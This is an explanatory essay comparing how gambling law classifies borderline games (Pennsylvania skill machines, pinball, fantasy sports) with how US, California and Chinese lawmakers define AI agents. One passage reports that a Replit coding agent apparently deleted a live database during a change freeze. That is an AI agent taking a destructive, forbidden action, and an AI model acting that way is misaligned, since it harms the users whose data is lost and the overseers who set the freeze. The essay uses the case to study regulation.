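# How regulators classify borderline technologies: gambling law and the definition of AI agents

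## Why classification matters and how gambling is defined

Many laws apply only to certain kinds of products, such as slot machines, medicines or securities. When a company sells something that resembles a regulated product but is not clearly one, the police or an agency first decides whether the law applies, and a court usually makes the final decision. Gambling law has an unusually long record of these decisions because sellers have kept inventing new games for more than a century. Lawmakers now face similar decisions about artificial intelligence (AI).

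### One machine, two labels

The Pennsylvania Skill machine looks like a slot machine. Justice David Wecht (2026), writing for the Pennsylvania Supreme Court in *In re: Three Pennsylvania Skill Amusement Devices*, described how it works. A player puts in cash, bets between 8 cents and $4 on a spin, and wins money if the symbols on three virtual reels match. Unlike a casino slot machine, it offers a memory game called "Follow Me" after a losing spin. Coloured dots flash in a random order, and the player has to repeat the sequence, which grows by one step each round. A player who completes all 25 rounds receives 105 percent of the bet, which is a profit of 20 cents on the largest bet. The state says this takes about twelve minutes, so a player with a perfect memory could make a dollar an hour.

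For twelve years the memory game kept the machine outside Pennsylvania's gambling law. Courts there treated a device as a gambling device only if chance outweighed skill in deciding the result, and in 2014 a county court found that this one was a game of skill. The manufacturer and its partners used the ruling to reassure customers. Machines of this type spread to gas stations, laundromats and pizza parlours, until the state had an estimated 70,000 of them. On 15 June 2026, the state supreme court ruled that the machine was a slot machine and always had been. It suspended its order for 120 days, giving the legislature time to change the law.

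The legislature let the deadline pass. Legalisation had broad support (The Express, *The legislature didn't act on skill games*, 2026), but the two chambers could not agree on how to regulate and tax the machines. On 14 October police began enforcing the ruling against machines that had not changed since May, although their legal classification had. One distributor's business effectively ended that day (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, *Layoffs and business closures loom*, 2026). Three weeks later, officers had visited 12,202 premises and found machines still in place at 68 (The Express, *Pa. State Police report near-total compliance on skill games removal*, 2026).

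That label determines who may run a machine and how it is taxed. *PSP Reminds Businesses and Establishments Across the Commonwealth* (2026), from Pennsylvania State Police, explains that only licensed casinos and certain licensed truck stops may run slot machines in the state, and that unplugging one is not enough to comply. A full casino licence starts with a $50 million fee. The state's revenue department put the tax at 34 percent of gross terminal revenue (roughly, bets minus payouts) plus a local share. The Center Square's *Court ruling sets up debate on taxing ‘skill games’* (2026) gives 52 percent, presumably because it counts further levies.

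Casinos must also keep out anyone under 21, and two received $120,000 in fines for underage gaming violations (Pennsylvania Gaming Control Board, *Underage Gaming Violations Lead to $120,000 in Fines for Two PA Casinos*). The board had complained that skill games in shops had no such controls. Anyone who knowingly sets up, sells or leases an unlicensed slot machine also commits a misdemeanour, and police may seize the machine and the cash inside. None of these rules applied to the same machine while it counted as a game of skill.

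### The three-element definition

American law commonly defines gambling by three elements: the player pays something, which lawyers call consideration; chance decides the outcome; and the winner receives a prize. An activity that lacks any of these elements is not gambling.

| Activity | Payment | Chance | Prize | Gambling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chess tournament with an entry fee | Yes | No | Yes | No |
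| Free prize draw | No | Yes | Yes | No |

A lottery player buys a ticket, waits for a random draw and may win money, so all three elements are present. A state can still permit what it classifies as gambling, and Pennsylvania's criminal code makes an exception for the state's own lottery. Entrants in a chess tournament also pay and compete for a prize, but the better player tends to win. Luck alone decides a free prize draw, but entrants pay nothing. The law firm Klein Moynihan Turco advised in *Games Of Skill V. Games Of Chance* (2018) that a game without payment, or a game of skill, is legal in most jurisdictions.

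Taking away the prize has the same effect. In 1993 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court considered pizza-shop machines that gave out tokens redeemable for children's toys. The toys were always worth less than the cost of playing, so the court found that the machines offered no reward in the legal sense and were not gambling devices.

Courts have struggled with every part of this definition. Kinnaird (2023), in *Reconsidering The Legal Definition of Gambling*, argues that it was never meant for gambling in general. The case lawyers most often cite for it, *FCC v. American Broadcasting Co.* (1954), concerned a federal ban on broadcasting any "lottery, gift enterprise, or similar scheme". Courts then applied the definition to card games, machines and contests, and in Kinnaird's view they bent its elements to fit their intuitions about what the law ought to prohibit.

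Chance is the hardest element to define. States disagree about how much of it makes a game one of chance, and in 1975 Nebraska's highest court upheld a ruling that even chess and checkers were games of chance. Payment is also hard to define. In contract law, almost any act that a promoter asks for can count as consideration, perhaps even tuning in to a programme. The 1954 decision moved away from that theory, and many states now ask whether the player gave up something of economic value. They still disagree about contests that offer free entry alongside paid entry. Loot boxes, which are video game purchases with random contents, have revived the question of what counts as a prize. Britain's Gambling Commission declined to class them as gambling where the items had no use outside the game.

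### Why every definition catches too much or too little

Legislators worry that people will lose more than they can afford in pursuit of an unlikely win. An inspector cannot see that harm by looking at a machine, so statutes use a stand-in made up of things an inspector can see, such as a slot for money, a random result and a payout. The stand-in never matches the harm exactly. Most definitions are both over-inclusive, catching things the rule was not meant for, and under-inclusive, missing things it was meant for.

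Pennsylvania's test for gambling machines was first too narrow and is now arguably too broad. The older test allowed tens of thousands of machines that paid out on spinning reels. The state supreme court instead applied the statutory definition of a slot machine, which covers pay-to-play machines that may award cash, merchandise or "anything of value whatsoever", whether the player wins by skill or by luck. Read literally, that could include a claw machine. Scolnick (2026), in *Skill games decision in Pa. could ban arcade games without legislative regulation*, lists pinball and Skee-Ball among the other games at risk and quotes a law professor who considers them gambling devices unless the law changes.

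Wecht wrote that if the legislature's words led to raids on children's arcades, "then so be it", and the legislature could amend them. The state attorney general's office has said that it will concentrate on games played for financial gain. That probably protects arcades for now, but their owners must rely on a prosecutor's priorities instead of the statute. Alabama chose a firmer remedy and exempted certain machines that give out toys, novelties and other noncash prizes. But an exemption also has to be defined, which creates its own borderline cases. For example, Alabama's list of prizes includes gift certificates, which are close to cash.

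Lawmakers also have to decide how precise to be. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, settles the answer in advance. A standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, states a general aim and leaves somebody to apply it to the facts afterwards. Rules take effort to write but little to apply, and they let businesses know where they stand, which also helps those looking for a way around them. Standards are harder to design around because nobody knows beforehand exactly what will satisfy them, but that uncertainty is also the main complaint against them.

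Kinnaird wants to move gambling law towards a standard. Some American courts in the early twentieth century asked whether an activity appealed to the "gambling instinct". He would revive that question in two steps, asking first whether the parties made a contract whose payoff depended on an uncertain event, and then whether the hope of a disproportionately large return induced the player to pay. Under this test, a memory game worth 20 cents would hardly matter, because the jackpot is what induces players to pay. Critics answer that judges would apply the test differently from one game to the next. Kinnaird accepts that the old cases were too subjective, but hopes that research on gambling behaviour can supply firmer indicators.

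The objection is especially strong when the penalty is criminal. People should be able to tell what is a crime before they do it, and American courts generally resolve doubts about a criminal statute in favour of the accused. An intermediate Pennsylvania court invoked that principle in 2023 when it declined to read the criminal ban on slot machines broadly. Vague wording in a criminal law can therefore lead courts to read a category more narrowly than its drafters hoped. It can also mislead people acting in good faith. Wecht acknowledged that many Pennsylvanians had reasonably relied on the earlier rulings and gave that as a reason for delaying the order.

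A firm engages in regulatory arbitrage when it changes a product's legal form or location to get lighter rules but keeps its substance the same. A company that stops paying prizes has changed what it sells, which is real compliance, and the law has arguably worked. Whether a company that adds a memory game has done the same depends on what counts as the product's substance, and the two sides in Pennsylvania disagreed about that. The state's lawyers wrote that "'Follow Me' isn't there for the players; it's there for the lawyers." The businesses replied that the state had no adequate evidence of how people actually played, and that customers had been buying a similar memory toy, Simon, for nearly fifty years. The trial court refused to consider ordinary use and found it enough that a skilful player could, hypothetically, come out ahead every time.

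The manufacturer also argued that its device could not be a slot machine because the statute defined one partly as a device "approved by the Pennsylvania Gaming Control Board", and the board had never approved it. Wecht conceded that the grammar allowed this reading but rejected it because it would let any operator escape the licensing law by not applying for a licence. Manufacturers and operators kept looking for a lawful form after the ruling. By November the state police were rebutting their claims that the order did not cover machines that take no money or work like a "sweepstakes".

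### The vocabulary of AI law

Definitions of AI raise the same problem of fit. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), a handbook for people who draft and interpret laws, starts from the position that no single definition of AI is correct for every legal purpose. It finds that legislators copy definitions from one statute to another, often for quite different purposes. A 2018 US defence statute, a source for many later laws, gives five alternative descriptions of AI. One covers any machine or program that can do its job in changing, unpredictable conditions "without significant human oversight", which might include a good autopilot. The handbook argues that statutory wording now matters more in the United States because a 2024 Supreme Court decision, *Loper Bright*, weakened federal agencies' authority to interpret unclear statutes.

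A *model* is the trained core of an AI product, a very large set of numbers that a computer has adjusted during training so that they turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A *system* is the model together with the software around it, including the screen the user sees, the standing instructions, the filters and the connections to other programs, and one model can be part of thousands of systems.

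An *AI agent* is software that uses a model to plan and take several actions towards a goal. Asked to arrange a trip, for example, it might compare flights, fill in the forms and pay. Statutes that define agents do not agree on the details. A *tool*, in the legal sense, is an instrument whose acts a court treats as the acts of the person using it. If an agent is only a tool, the traveller who sent it out has bought the ticket, and must answer for it if the agent bought the wrong one. (Engineers also use "tool" for a program that an agent can operate, such as a web browser, which is a different thing.)

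*FLOP* stands for floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic. The total FLOP used in training measures how much computing went into a model. Several US laws use this total to define a *frontier model*, their category for the most capable general-purpose models, requiring more than 10^26 FLOP. A chip that performed 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach that threshold, so developers run many thousands of chips at once.

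Legislators face the same kind of choice with AI as with gambling because they must attach duties to terms such as "agent" and "frontier model" while the products those terms describe are still changing. Any feature they choose as the test will cover some harmless products and miss some dangerous ones, and developers will know which feature to leave out to avoid the duties.

### Four ways to draw the line

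One approach is to classify products by function, meaning what they do, regardless of what their sellers call them. The gambling-instinct test is an example, as would be a law covering any software that can spend a user's money without asking first. Supporters argue that function is most closely tied to the harm and stays the same when a product is renamed.

Others prefer a numerical threshold, such as a set amount of training FLOP or annual revenue. The European Union already does this for online platforms, where extra duties begin at 45 million monthly users. A threshold avoids arguments about the nature of the product, provided the measured quantity continues to track the risk.

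Regulators could also decline to create a new category. Fraud, negligence and contract law apply to people who use AI as they do to anyone else, and on this view a special definition mostly adds a new boundary for lawyers to dispute.

The remaining option is to name the product in a statute. In 2017, Pennsylvania's legislature added "skill slot machine" and "hybrid slot machine" to its gaming law after the machines had begun to spread. But a lower court held in 2019 that the law governed only licensed machines, and the supreme court did not correct that ruling for another seven years.

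## The case for classifying by function: skill and chance in games

New York first tried to limit gambling by naming a product. From 1821 until 1894, its constitution prohibited lotteries but no other form of gambling. Statutes made betting on horse races illegal, but the legislature could change them, and in 1887 it began allowing bets at racetracks for part of the year. In response, a constitutional convention in 1894 extended the prohibition to pool-selling and bookmaking, two ways of organising bets on races, and to "any other kind of gambling", according to *White v. Cuomo*, a ruling on fantasy sports by the state's highest court (DiFiore, 2022).

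Delegates wanted the catch-all because they expected evasion. Judge Wilson, dissenting in the same case, quoted one delegate who thought gamblers and their attorneys would have a new device within three months if the clause named only existing practices. Another thought it would take them twenty-four hours. The convention adopted the wider wording by 109 votes to 4.

The delegates' fear is still the best argument for classifying products by function. A list covers only what its drafters have seen, while a functional test also covers products invented after the law passed, so a statute older than video games can apply to a loot box if it works like a lottery. A functional test also applies the same rules to two firms that sell the same thing under different names.

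The convention never defined gambling, so courts had to decide which function mattered. A 1904 ruling by the state's highest court helped settle the question in New York. In 1903 a tobacco trade paper had advertised prizes for the closest estimates of how many cigars the federal government would tax that November. Nobody drew a ticket, and a lower court thought readers who knew the trade could estimate better than those who did not. The highest court still classed the contest as a lottery. It accepted that every game involves some luck and some skill, and held that what counts is "the dominating element that determines the result".

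### Four tests for chance

That formula is now the usual American rule. *Better Good Than Lucky* (2024), a law review note about poker, describes it alongside three rivals.

| Test | A paid game with a prize is gambling if | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Predominance | chance decides the outcome more than skill does | Most states |
| Material element | chance matters substantially, even when skill matters more | A handful of states, and New York's criminal law |
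| Any-chance | chance plays any part | Several states, including Texas |
| Gambling instinct | it appeals to the players' urge to gamble | A few courts, mostly in the 1930s |

Scrabble shows how the three tests differ. Players draw their tiles blind, so it is a game of chance under the any-chance test. Under the material element test, a court could classify it either way, since a bad draw can lose a game. Under the predominance test, it is a game of skill as long as vocabulary and tactics affect the outcome more than the tiles do.

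Burke (2020), in *Dew-Becker v. Wu*, explained why the Illinois Supreme Court preferred the predominance test. She called the any-chance test "essentially no test at all", because luck affects even chess, through who plays white or whether an opponent is ill. She thought the material element test left too much to each judge's idea of what is material. In her view, the predominance test gives courts a workable rule they can apply consistently.

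The other tests have merits too. Courts that apply the any-chance test generally do so because they read their state's wording as requiring it, and the test spares them from weighing luck against skill. The material element test suits a state concerned about ordinary players, because a game can reward experts for their skill while everyone else is guessing. New York's legislature wrote that test into its criminal law in 1965.

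Courts that agree on predominance do not all define it the same way. Alaska's supreme court set four conditions for a game of skill: players must have a real opportunity to use skill and enough information to do so; the general class of players must possess that skill; players must know what standard the contest applies; and skill must control the result. That last condition is much harder to meet than a requirement that skill outweigh luck.

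Under the gambling instinct test, only a game's effect on the player matters, and courts don't weigh skill against chance. This arguably makes it the most functional of the four tests. In 1927 Wisconsin's highest court considered a machine on which one play could entitle the customer to collect between 2 and 20 trade checks, a kind of token, on the next. The court reasoned that the machine's whole attraction was the hope of that next play, without which such devices "would never have been placed upon the market". Kinnaird, in *Reconsidering The Legal Definition of Gambling*, writes that the test peaked in the 1930s and declined after the 1950s, when American society's moral judgement of gambling changed.

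### Pinball

Manufacturers called pinball a game of skill almost from the start. According to The Strong, a museum of play, Montague Redgrave used those words in an 1871 patent for a table with a spring-loaded plunger, which let players judge the force of each shot. Early machines had no flippers. In 1933 the manufacturer Bally released one that paid out money automatically, and pinball spread through general stores and candy shops.

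Two years later New York City prosecuted Jacob Mirowsky, a shopkeeper with a machine on his premises, for maintaining a gambling room. His lawyers brought in three young men with a reputation as good players and had them play for the judges. The men could not put the ball where the judges asked, and they scored little better than a detective who "played as an amateur". The court found Mirowsky guilty, although one judge complained that the authorities ought to agree on what the machines were.

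New York City banned pinball in 1942, and police seized and destroyed about 3,000 machines, according to Gizmodo's *How Pinball Machines Became Legal Again With One Shot*. Flippers, introduced in 1947, let players aim the ball and hit it back up the table, so the product had changed on any functional test. According to 99% Invisible's *For Amusement Only*, flippers should have changed pinball's legal status, but the industry still had to prove it. The ban applied to machines with or without flippers and lasted until 1976.

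Los Angeles lifted its own ban in 1974, and in April 1976 New York's city council agreed to a hearing (Mental Floss' *How Pearl Harbor Led to a War on Pinball*). The industry set out to show that pinball took skill (Reason, 2010), so it chose the best player it could find, a 26-year-old magazine editor named Roger Sharpe. Sharpe had to play on the backup machine, and one council member remained unimpressed. Sharpe then announced which lane the next ball would go through, pulled the plunger, and was right (Gizmodo's *How One Perfect Shot Saved Pinball From Being Illegal*). The council repealed the ban.

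Sharpe's shot was impressive but weak evidence. It proved that an expert could control the ball, but it did not show how much control the average customer had, which is what matters under Alaska's conditions. The 1935 trial, though tiny, was in some ways a better experiment because it compared good players with an ordinary one. Accounts also disagree about whether Sharpe's ball touched a flipper. If he used only the plunger, as The Strong reports, he demonstrated a kind of skill that Mirowsky's machine also allowed.

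### Fantasy sports in Illinois and New York

In daily fantasy sports, players pay to enter a contest, pick a team of real athletes within a fixed budget, and score points for what those athletes do in that day's games. In April 2016, Colin Dew-Becker and Andrew Wu each paid $109 to play one such contest on the website FanDuel, and each picked nine professional basketball players. Wu won 221.1 to 96.3 and collected $200, and FanDuel kept the remaining $18. Dew-Becker then sued to get his money back under an Illinois law that lets people recover gambling losses from the winner.

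In April 2020 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled against Dew-Becker. It adopted the predominance test and relied on several statistical studies to find that skill mostly decides head-to-head fantasy contests, so he had not been gambling.

Two months earlier a New York court had reached the opposite conclusion about the same kind of contest. New York's legislature had legalised fantasy sports in 2016, after a campaign by the industry, but the state constitution still prohibited gambling. In *White v Cuomo*, an intermediate appeals court ruled that the contests broke that prohibition (Mulvey, 2020). The court accepted that chosen line-ups beat random ones and that players improve with practice. But it applied the material element test and based its decision on the fact that entrants cannot control how the athletes perform. Two lawyers at the firm Skadden reported the objection that this amounts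 to an any-chance test, because no amount of skill could satisfy it.

New York's highest court reversed that decision in March 2022, by four votes to three. DiFiore held that when voters adopted the 1894 clause, "a game of chance" was understood to mean one that chance dominated. The choice of test settled this part of the case, because the state's lawyer had told the judges that nobody disputed that skill predominated (New York Court of Appeals, *Oral Argument Transcript*). In *New York Court Changes Definition of Gambling*, the gambling-law scholar Rose (2022), who had predicted that the court would apply the material element test, accused the majority of changing the definition. The criminal law still uses the 1965 wording, and DiFiore left the legislature free to prohibit more than the constitution does.

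The constitution also prohibits betting on other people's contests, however skilful the bettor. DiFiore answered that fantasy players compete in a game of their own, for prizes that a neutral operator fixes in advance. Wilson thought that fantasy players use their skill to choose a bet, like a racegoer who studies form for hours and then bets on three horses to finish in the first three places. New York had needed a constitutional amendment to allow that kind of bet. Spelling-bee contestants control how well they spell, Wilson wrote, but "I do not control Tom Brady's performance in a football game."

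Justice Karmeier had made a similar argument in his Illinois dissent. Runners in a footrace can speed up if they fall behind, but people who bet on the race can only watch, however much they know about running. On this view, the relevant function is control over the result, which a fantasy player gives up when the games begin.

Nevada avoided the dispute by treating fantasy contests as gambling that is legal with a licence. According to Gibson Dunn (2020), more than twenty other states had passed laws that declared the contests not to be gambling or otherwise regulated them as lawful.

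### Measuring skill from results

*Luck and the Law* (Getty, Li and colleagues, 2018) was one of the studies that persuaded the Illinois court. In January 2015, FanDuel had asked the MIT engineer Anette Hosoi, a co-author, to analyse its contests (Nautilus' *Are Fantasy Sports Really Gambling*). FanDuel supplied the data and part of the funding but had no editorial control. The data covered two seasons of fantasy baseball, basketball, American football and hockey, with more than 300,000 players in football alone.

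The researchers first compared line-ups that people chose with line-ups that a computer picked at random within the budget. The human line-ups won about 95 percent of the time in basketball, 86 percent in football, 73 percent in baseball and 68 percent in hockey. This shows that contestants' decisions matter, but not that they matter more than luck, especially when both contestants choose carefully.

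Their main measure is based on whether success lasts. They split each player's contests, in order, into two halves and compare the share won in the first half, *p*, with the share won in the second, *q*. If only luck matters, both shares approach 50 percent for every player as the number of contests grows, and *p* does not predict *q*. If skill matters, some players win more than half of their contests in both periods and others win less than half.

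The researchers turned this into two quantities for each player:

- *S* = (*p* + *q* − 1)/√2, which measures how far the whole record is from an even one
- *T* = (*q* − *p*)/√2, which measures how much the record changed between the halves

They squared each quantity and divided the result by the variance that chance alone would produce over that number of contests, so that long records counted for more. They then averaged over all players to get *A* from the *S* values and *B* from the *T* values. The score is *R\** = 1 − *B*/*A*. In a game of pure luck, the two averages are about equal and the score is near 0. In a game of pure skill, players' records differ from each other but stay steady over time, so *B* is much smaller than *A* and the score approaches 1.

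A simulation of coin flipping scored about 0, as it should. The fantasy scores depended on how many contests the players had entered. They passed one half among players with at least about 5 contests in basketball, 20 in baseball, 25 in football and 40 in hockey. People tend to quit after a losing streak, which makes short records look worse than they should, so Getty and colleagues left out each player's last five contests.

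This is good evidence that some people are persistently better at fantasy sports than others. It is much weaker evidence on the question before the Illinois court, which concerned one contest between two men, because a single contest has no halves to compare. Burke quoted the study's statement that in basketball "skill is always the dominant factor", but that came from a separate calculation. The researchers tested whether results looked more like coin flips or like a strict ranking where the better player always wins, and their method classified even games between those extremes as one or the other. The finding therefore does not establish that skill outweighs luck in a single contest. Karmeier also objected that neither side had put the studies in evidence, so nobody had had the chance to challenge them.

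The score also depends on who is playing. A professional golfer will almost certainly beat a novice, but luck matters far more between two professionals. *Ludometrics (2018)*, a study of luck in games and sports, finds that among only the best players luck usually decides most of the outcome, however much skill the game takes. A website that separates beginners from experts therefore makes its contests depend more on luck. Pricing athletes more accurately has the same effect, because a skilled player would find no bargains if every price exactly matched the athlete's expected score.

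Statisticians do not agree on a definition of a skill game either. Mike Orkin, who has consulted on gambling games, proposed in the magazine Chance that a game is skill-based if at least one player wins significantly more often than guessing would explain. He examined a fantasy-style game in which players needed two correct predictions to win, so a guesser would win a quarter of the time. Of the 1,460 people who had made at least 20 such bets, 50 passed his test. The best of them had won 197 of 473 bets. Orkin concluded that the game did not involve a material degree of chance, although guessing could explain the results of the other 1,410 players. A court concerned about those players could use the same figures to reach the opposite conclusion.

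### How long to count

Suppose a player has a 55 percent chance of winning each head-to-head contest and the contests are independent. The table shows how often that player will have won more than half of them, and how often the player will have made a profit at Dew-Becker's stakes, where each contest costs $109 to enter and pays the winner $200.

| Contests played | Won more than half | Made a profit |
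|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 25 | 69% | 54% |
| 100 | 82% | 54% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 61% |

The player's ability is the same in every row. In a single contest the better player loses 45 percent of the time, so the result looks mostly like luck. After 100 contests the better player is ahead about 82 percent of the time, and after 1,000 is practically certain to be ahead. The score devised by Getty and colleagues also rises with the number of contests. In a pool where half the players win 55 percent of the time and half win 45 percent, it is about 0.09 after 10 contests each, 0.5 after 99 and 0.91 after 1,000. A judge who applies the predominance test therefore has to choose a period over which to measure skill, and that choice can decide the case.

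Poker players have long complained that courts judge their game over too short a period. *Better Good Than Lucky* points out that courts often consider a single hand, in which the deal matters a lot, although people play for hours. No choice of period is neutral. Customers buy single contests, and Dew-Becker sued over one. A season is closer to how committed players experience the game, but most people on FanDuel entered only a few contests.

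FanDuel's fee meant that a player had to win 54.5 percent of contests at those stakes to break even. *The Predominate Goliath* (Meehan 2015) gives the usual fee at the rival site DraftKings as 10 percent of entries, which raises the break-even rate to 55.6 percent, so our 55 percent player would slowly lose money there. In the FanDuel data, the least active 99 percent of players fell into two groups, and both averaged below 54.5 percent in every sport and both seasons. New York's attorney general complained in 2015 that a few professionals were taking a disproportionate share of the jackpots. Strong evidence of skill supports that complaint, but under the predominance test it also puts the contests outside gambling law.

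### Whether courts bend the tests

Kinnaird's charge that courts fit the elements of gambling to their intuitions is most persuasive on poker. According to *Better Good Than Lucky*, many courts ask whether skill can override the luck of the deal instead of weighing skill against luck. Skill never can, because no player can control the deal, so evidence that good players win more makes no difference. The note argues that judges reason this way because they already regard poker as gambling.

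Wilson openly relied on common understanding. He argued that the skill tests cannot explain why buying shares is not gambling, because traders have no influence over the events that move prices, and he cited research suggesting that active investors do worse than the market average. Society exempts the stock market because it finds the market useful. He thought a court should say so and look at what people in 1894 would have called gambling.

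DiFiore replied that this leaves no standard at all. If gambling means whatever people commonly understand by it, judges can overrule an elected legislature based on their own ideas of common sense, and she thought "fixed objective standards" were essential to prevent that. A stated test at least requires a court to give reasons that the losing side can challenge with evidence. Those who ask about control can also say that they are applying a principle, because control, unlike win rates, distinguishes running a race from betting on one.

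That defence would be stronger if courts applied the principle evenly. Poker players keep making decisions after the deal, while fantasy players can do nothing once the games start, so poker has the better claim to be a game of skill if the test is control. Poker should also pass a test based on win rates, as Karmeier acknowledged when he warned that the majority's reasoning would legalise it. Yet Illinois appeals courts had classed poker as a game of chance, and the state's supreme court classed fantasy sports as a game of skill. The poker ruling dates from 1983, so the difference may partly reflect changing attitudes, but that is close to what the critics allege. DiFiore did give a reason for treating card games separately, arguing that the level of skill does not decide the matter when a game incorporates bets.

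Legislatures can leave less room for intuition by defining the function in more detail, as New York's 2016 law partly did. Operators must announce prizes before a contest starts and may not change them according to how many people enter. The result may not depend on the score of one game or the performance of a single athlete or team. An inspector can check these requirements by reading the contest rules. But the law also requires that winning results reflect the players' "relative knowledge and skill", and the inspector would still have to decide how many contests to count when judging that.

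## The case for defining AI agents by what they do

New York's judges had to choose which function makes a game gambling, and anyone who classifies AI by function faces a similar choice. For agents, the usual choice is the ability to take actions. A chatbot's bad advice about a database does no damage unless a programmer follows it. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on all changes, wiping out data on more than 1,200 executives. *SB 1106 (Cabaldon)* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection of a bill to define agents, uses the incident to show how the risks of agents differ from those of software that only produces text.

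The law firm Baker McKenzie describes the change as a move "from content into conduct". Disputes about chatbots have mostly concerned what people put into them and what they produced. An agent that issues refunds or commits its user to a deal also raises legal questions about authority, contracts and access to computers.

### Authority, records and revocation

Booking a hotel creates a commitment that looking one up does not, so the hotel and the traveller both need to know whether the software had authority to book. Davis Wright Tremaine, another law firm, gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than expected. The user clearly authorised a booking, but may not have authorised that one. The website may also object. In Amazon's suit against the AI company Perplexity, a court provisionally doubted that a customer's permission is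 enough to give an agent access.

Records matter because the user isn't watching the agent work. Someone who delegates a purchase may see only the receipt, whereas a chatbot's user sees the answer they asked for. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* points out that a developer can make a shopping agent favour retailers that share revenue with it, through instructions the user never sees. The legal scholar Christina Lee calls such developers "shadow principals" because they keep influencing an agent that supposedly works for someone else. Without a log, the user would struggle to discover such influence. Consumer law helps less than usual because it relies on buyers reading what sellers disclose, and the buyer has left that reading to the agent.

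An agent is also harder to stop than a chatbot, which a user can stop by closing the window. An agent may still have passwords, a card number and an unfinished task, and it may have given part of the task to another agent. To stop it, the user has to revoke its access on every website that still accepts its instructions.

These duties are the best argument for a separate category. Software that only answers questions makes no purchases to record and has no authority that could be revoked, so imposing the duties on all AI would mostly create paperwork. The definition therefore has to identify the software for which the duties are useful.

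### The electronic agent of 2000

Congress defined an "electronic agent" in the E-SIGN Act of 2000, which made electronic signatures valid across the United States. The term means a computer program or other automated means that someone uses "independently to initiate an action" or to respond to electronic records, at least partly "without review or action by an individual at the time".

The last condition, that no person is present when the program acts, decides whether it counts as an agent. The program doesn't have to plan, use AI or take more than one step, so an automatic email reply arguably qualifies.

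This broad definition did little harm because the Act mainly removes an obstacle to enforcing contracts. A court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". If Congress had required every electronic agent to register, the same definition would have covered millions of trivial programs. The Act also leaves courts to decide the hard question of when an agent's action is attributable to its user.

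### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* attaches duties to its definition of an AI agent. Warner introduced the bill on 21 July 2026, and it went to the Senate's commerce committee (U.S. Senate, 2026). It would let people send an agent of their choice to act for them on the largest online platforms, which could not simply shut the agent out. DLA Piper (2026) links the bill to one that Warner first introduced in 2019 to help people switch between platforms.

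That origin helps explain how the Office of Senator Mark Warner's June discussion draft, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), defines a "custodial user agent". The term means a "software-based agent" that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large platform on the user's behalf, in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". A platform is large if it had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year.

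Under the draft's definition, permission decides whether software counts as an agent. The definition does not mention autonomy or planning, and it never uses the term "artificial intelligence", which the draft defines elsewhere. It is also circular, because it uses the phrase "software-based agent" without explaining "agent".

The duties match the three concerns closely. An agent would have to keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user on request. Users would get an easy way to withdraw permission and promptly notify the platform. An agent could pass its authority to another company's agent only with the user's express consent, and the second agent would owe the same duties. Users could not waive any of these requirements. The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) argued that an agent with access to someone's email, shopping accounts and credit cards must behave much like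 a fiduciary, a person legally required to put a client's interests first.

The adjectives in the definition describe good behaviour, so on a literal reading, software that acts secretly or that nobody can stop is not a custodial user agent and owes none of the duties. The maker of the Pennsylvania Skill machine argued similarly that its device could not be a slot machine because the gaming board had never approved it. A court could still apply the duties to such software by treating the adjectives as terms of the user's permission, which an agent can breach. But it would be safer to define the agent first and list its obligations afterwards.

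The draft may also be too broad. It counts people who run an agent for themselves as providers, and providers must register with the Federal Trade Commission before their agents use the platforms' new interfaces. A hobbyist with a homemade shopping program might have to file the same registration as a large company. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that the bill, as introduced, does not settle when an agent's action legally binds its user.

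### Planning and action in California

California legislators tried to define agents by their abilities. The June 2026 version of SB 1106, by Senator Christopher Cabaldon, covered only "stochastic" AI, meaning AI whose output is partly random. The system also had to be able to pursue complicated goals by dividing up or delegating the work, carry out actions such as purchases, and reach outside its own or the user's network or command environment.

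The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which supported the bill if amended, objected that a system without randomness could be just as dangerous. It also objected to requiring all three abilities, because the definition would not cover a system that could act on outside services but could not leave its network independently. The committee's analysis likewise described the definition as "neither simple nor broad". It argued that a durable definition "focuses on what a system does, rather than how it does ...", because developers keep changing how systems work.

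The analysis also favoured starting with a broad definition, since legislators can narrow a term for one statute more easily than they can widen it later. California's definition of AI had spread to 13 sections of its codes within eighteen months. But a broad definition that does no harm in a bill about risk reports, like this one, could do a lot of harm if copied into a later statute that attaches penalties to it.

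The July version dropped the word "stochastic". It covered a system that pursues "multistep or abstract goals" by breaking them into tasks or delegating them, adjusts its behaviour "rather than waiting for user instruction or consent", and can act in the world. It excluded a system that both responds only to direct prompts and lacks access to a network or command line. GovBuddy's *SB 1106* (2026) reproduces the text, in which the list of actions ends mid-phrase with "or operating outside its own".

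An Assembly committee held the bill in August. The Senate had passed it 39–0 in May, but it was then titled "Data brokers" (FastDemocracy's *Data brokers* (2026)), so that vote was apparently not about agents.

Requiring several steps makes some sense, because errors accumulate. If an agent makes a mistake in 1 percent of its steps, independently, and nobody corrects them, a ten-step task will contain a mistake about 10 percent of the time, and a hundred-step task about 63 percent. But an agent can send a large payment to the wrong person in one step, so the number of steps is a poor guide to how much harm a single mistake can do.

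### Official definitions outside the United States

In May 2026 three Chinese agencies defined agents as intelligent systems capable of "autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution", according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). In the Chinese text, which Sinocism prints with a translation, the word for "autonomous" comes before the whole list, so autonomy is again the main element. The definition also includes memory, which is unusual. A shopping agent that forgets everything after each purchase might not qualify, unless remembering its current task is enough.

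The guidelines both promote and control agents, which may explain why nobody tightened the definition. They name 19 uses to encourage. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) attributes risks such as privacy leaks and unauthorised actions to agents' high autonomy and elevated permissions. The definition does not mention permissions, although they are central to that explanation.

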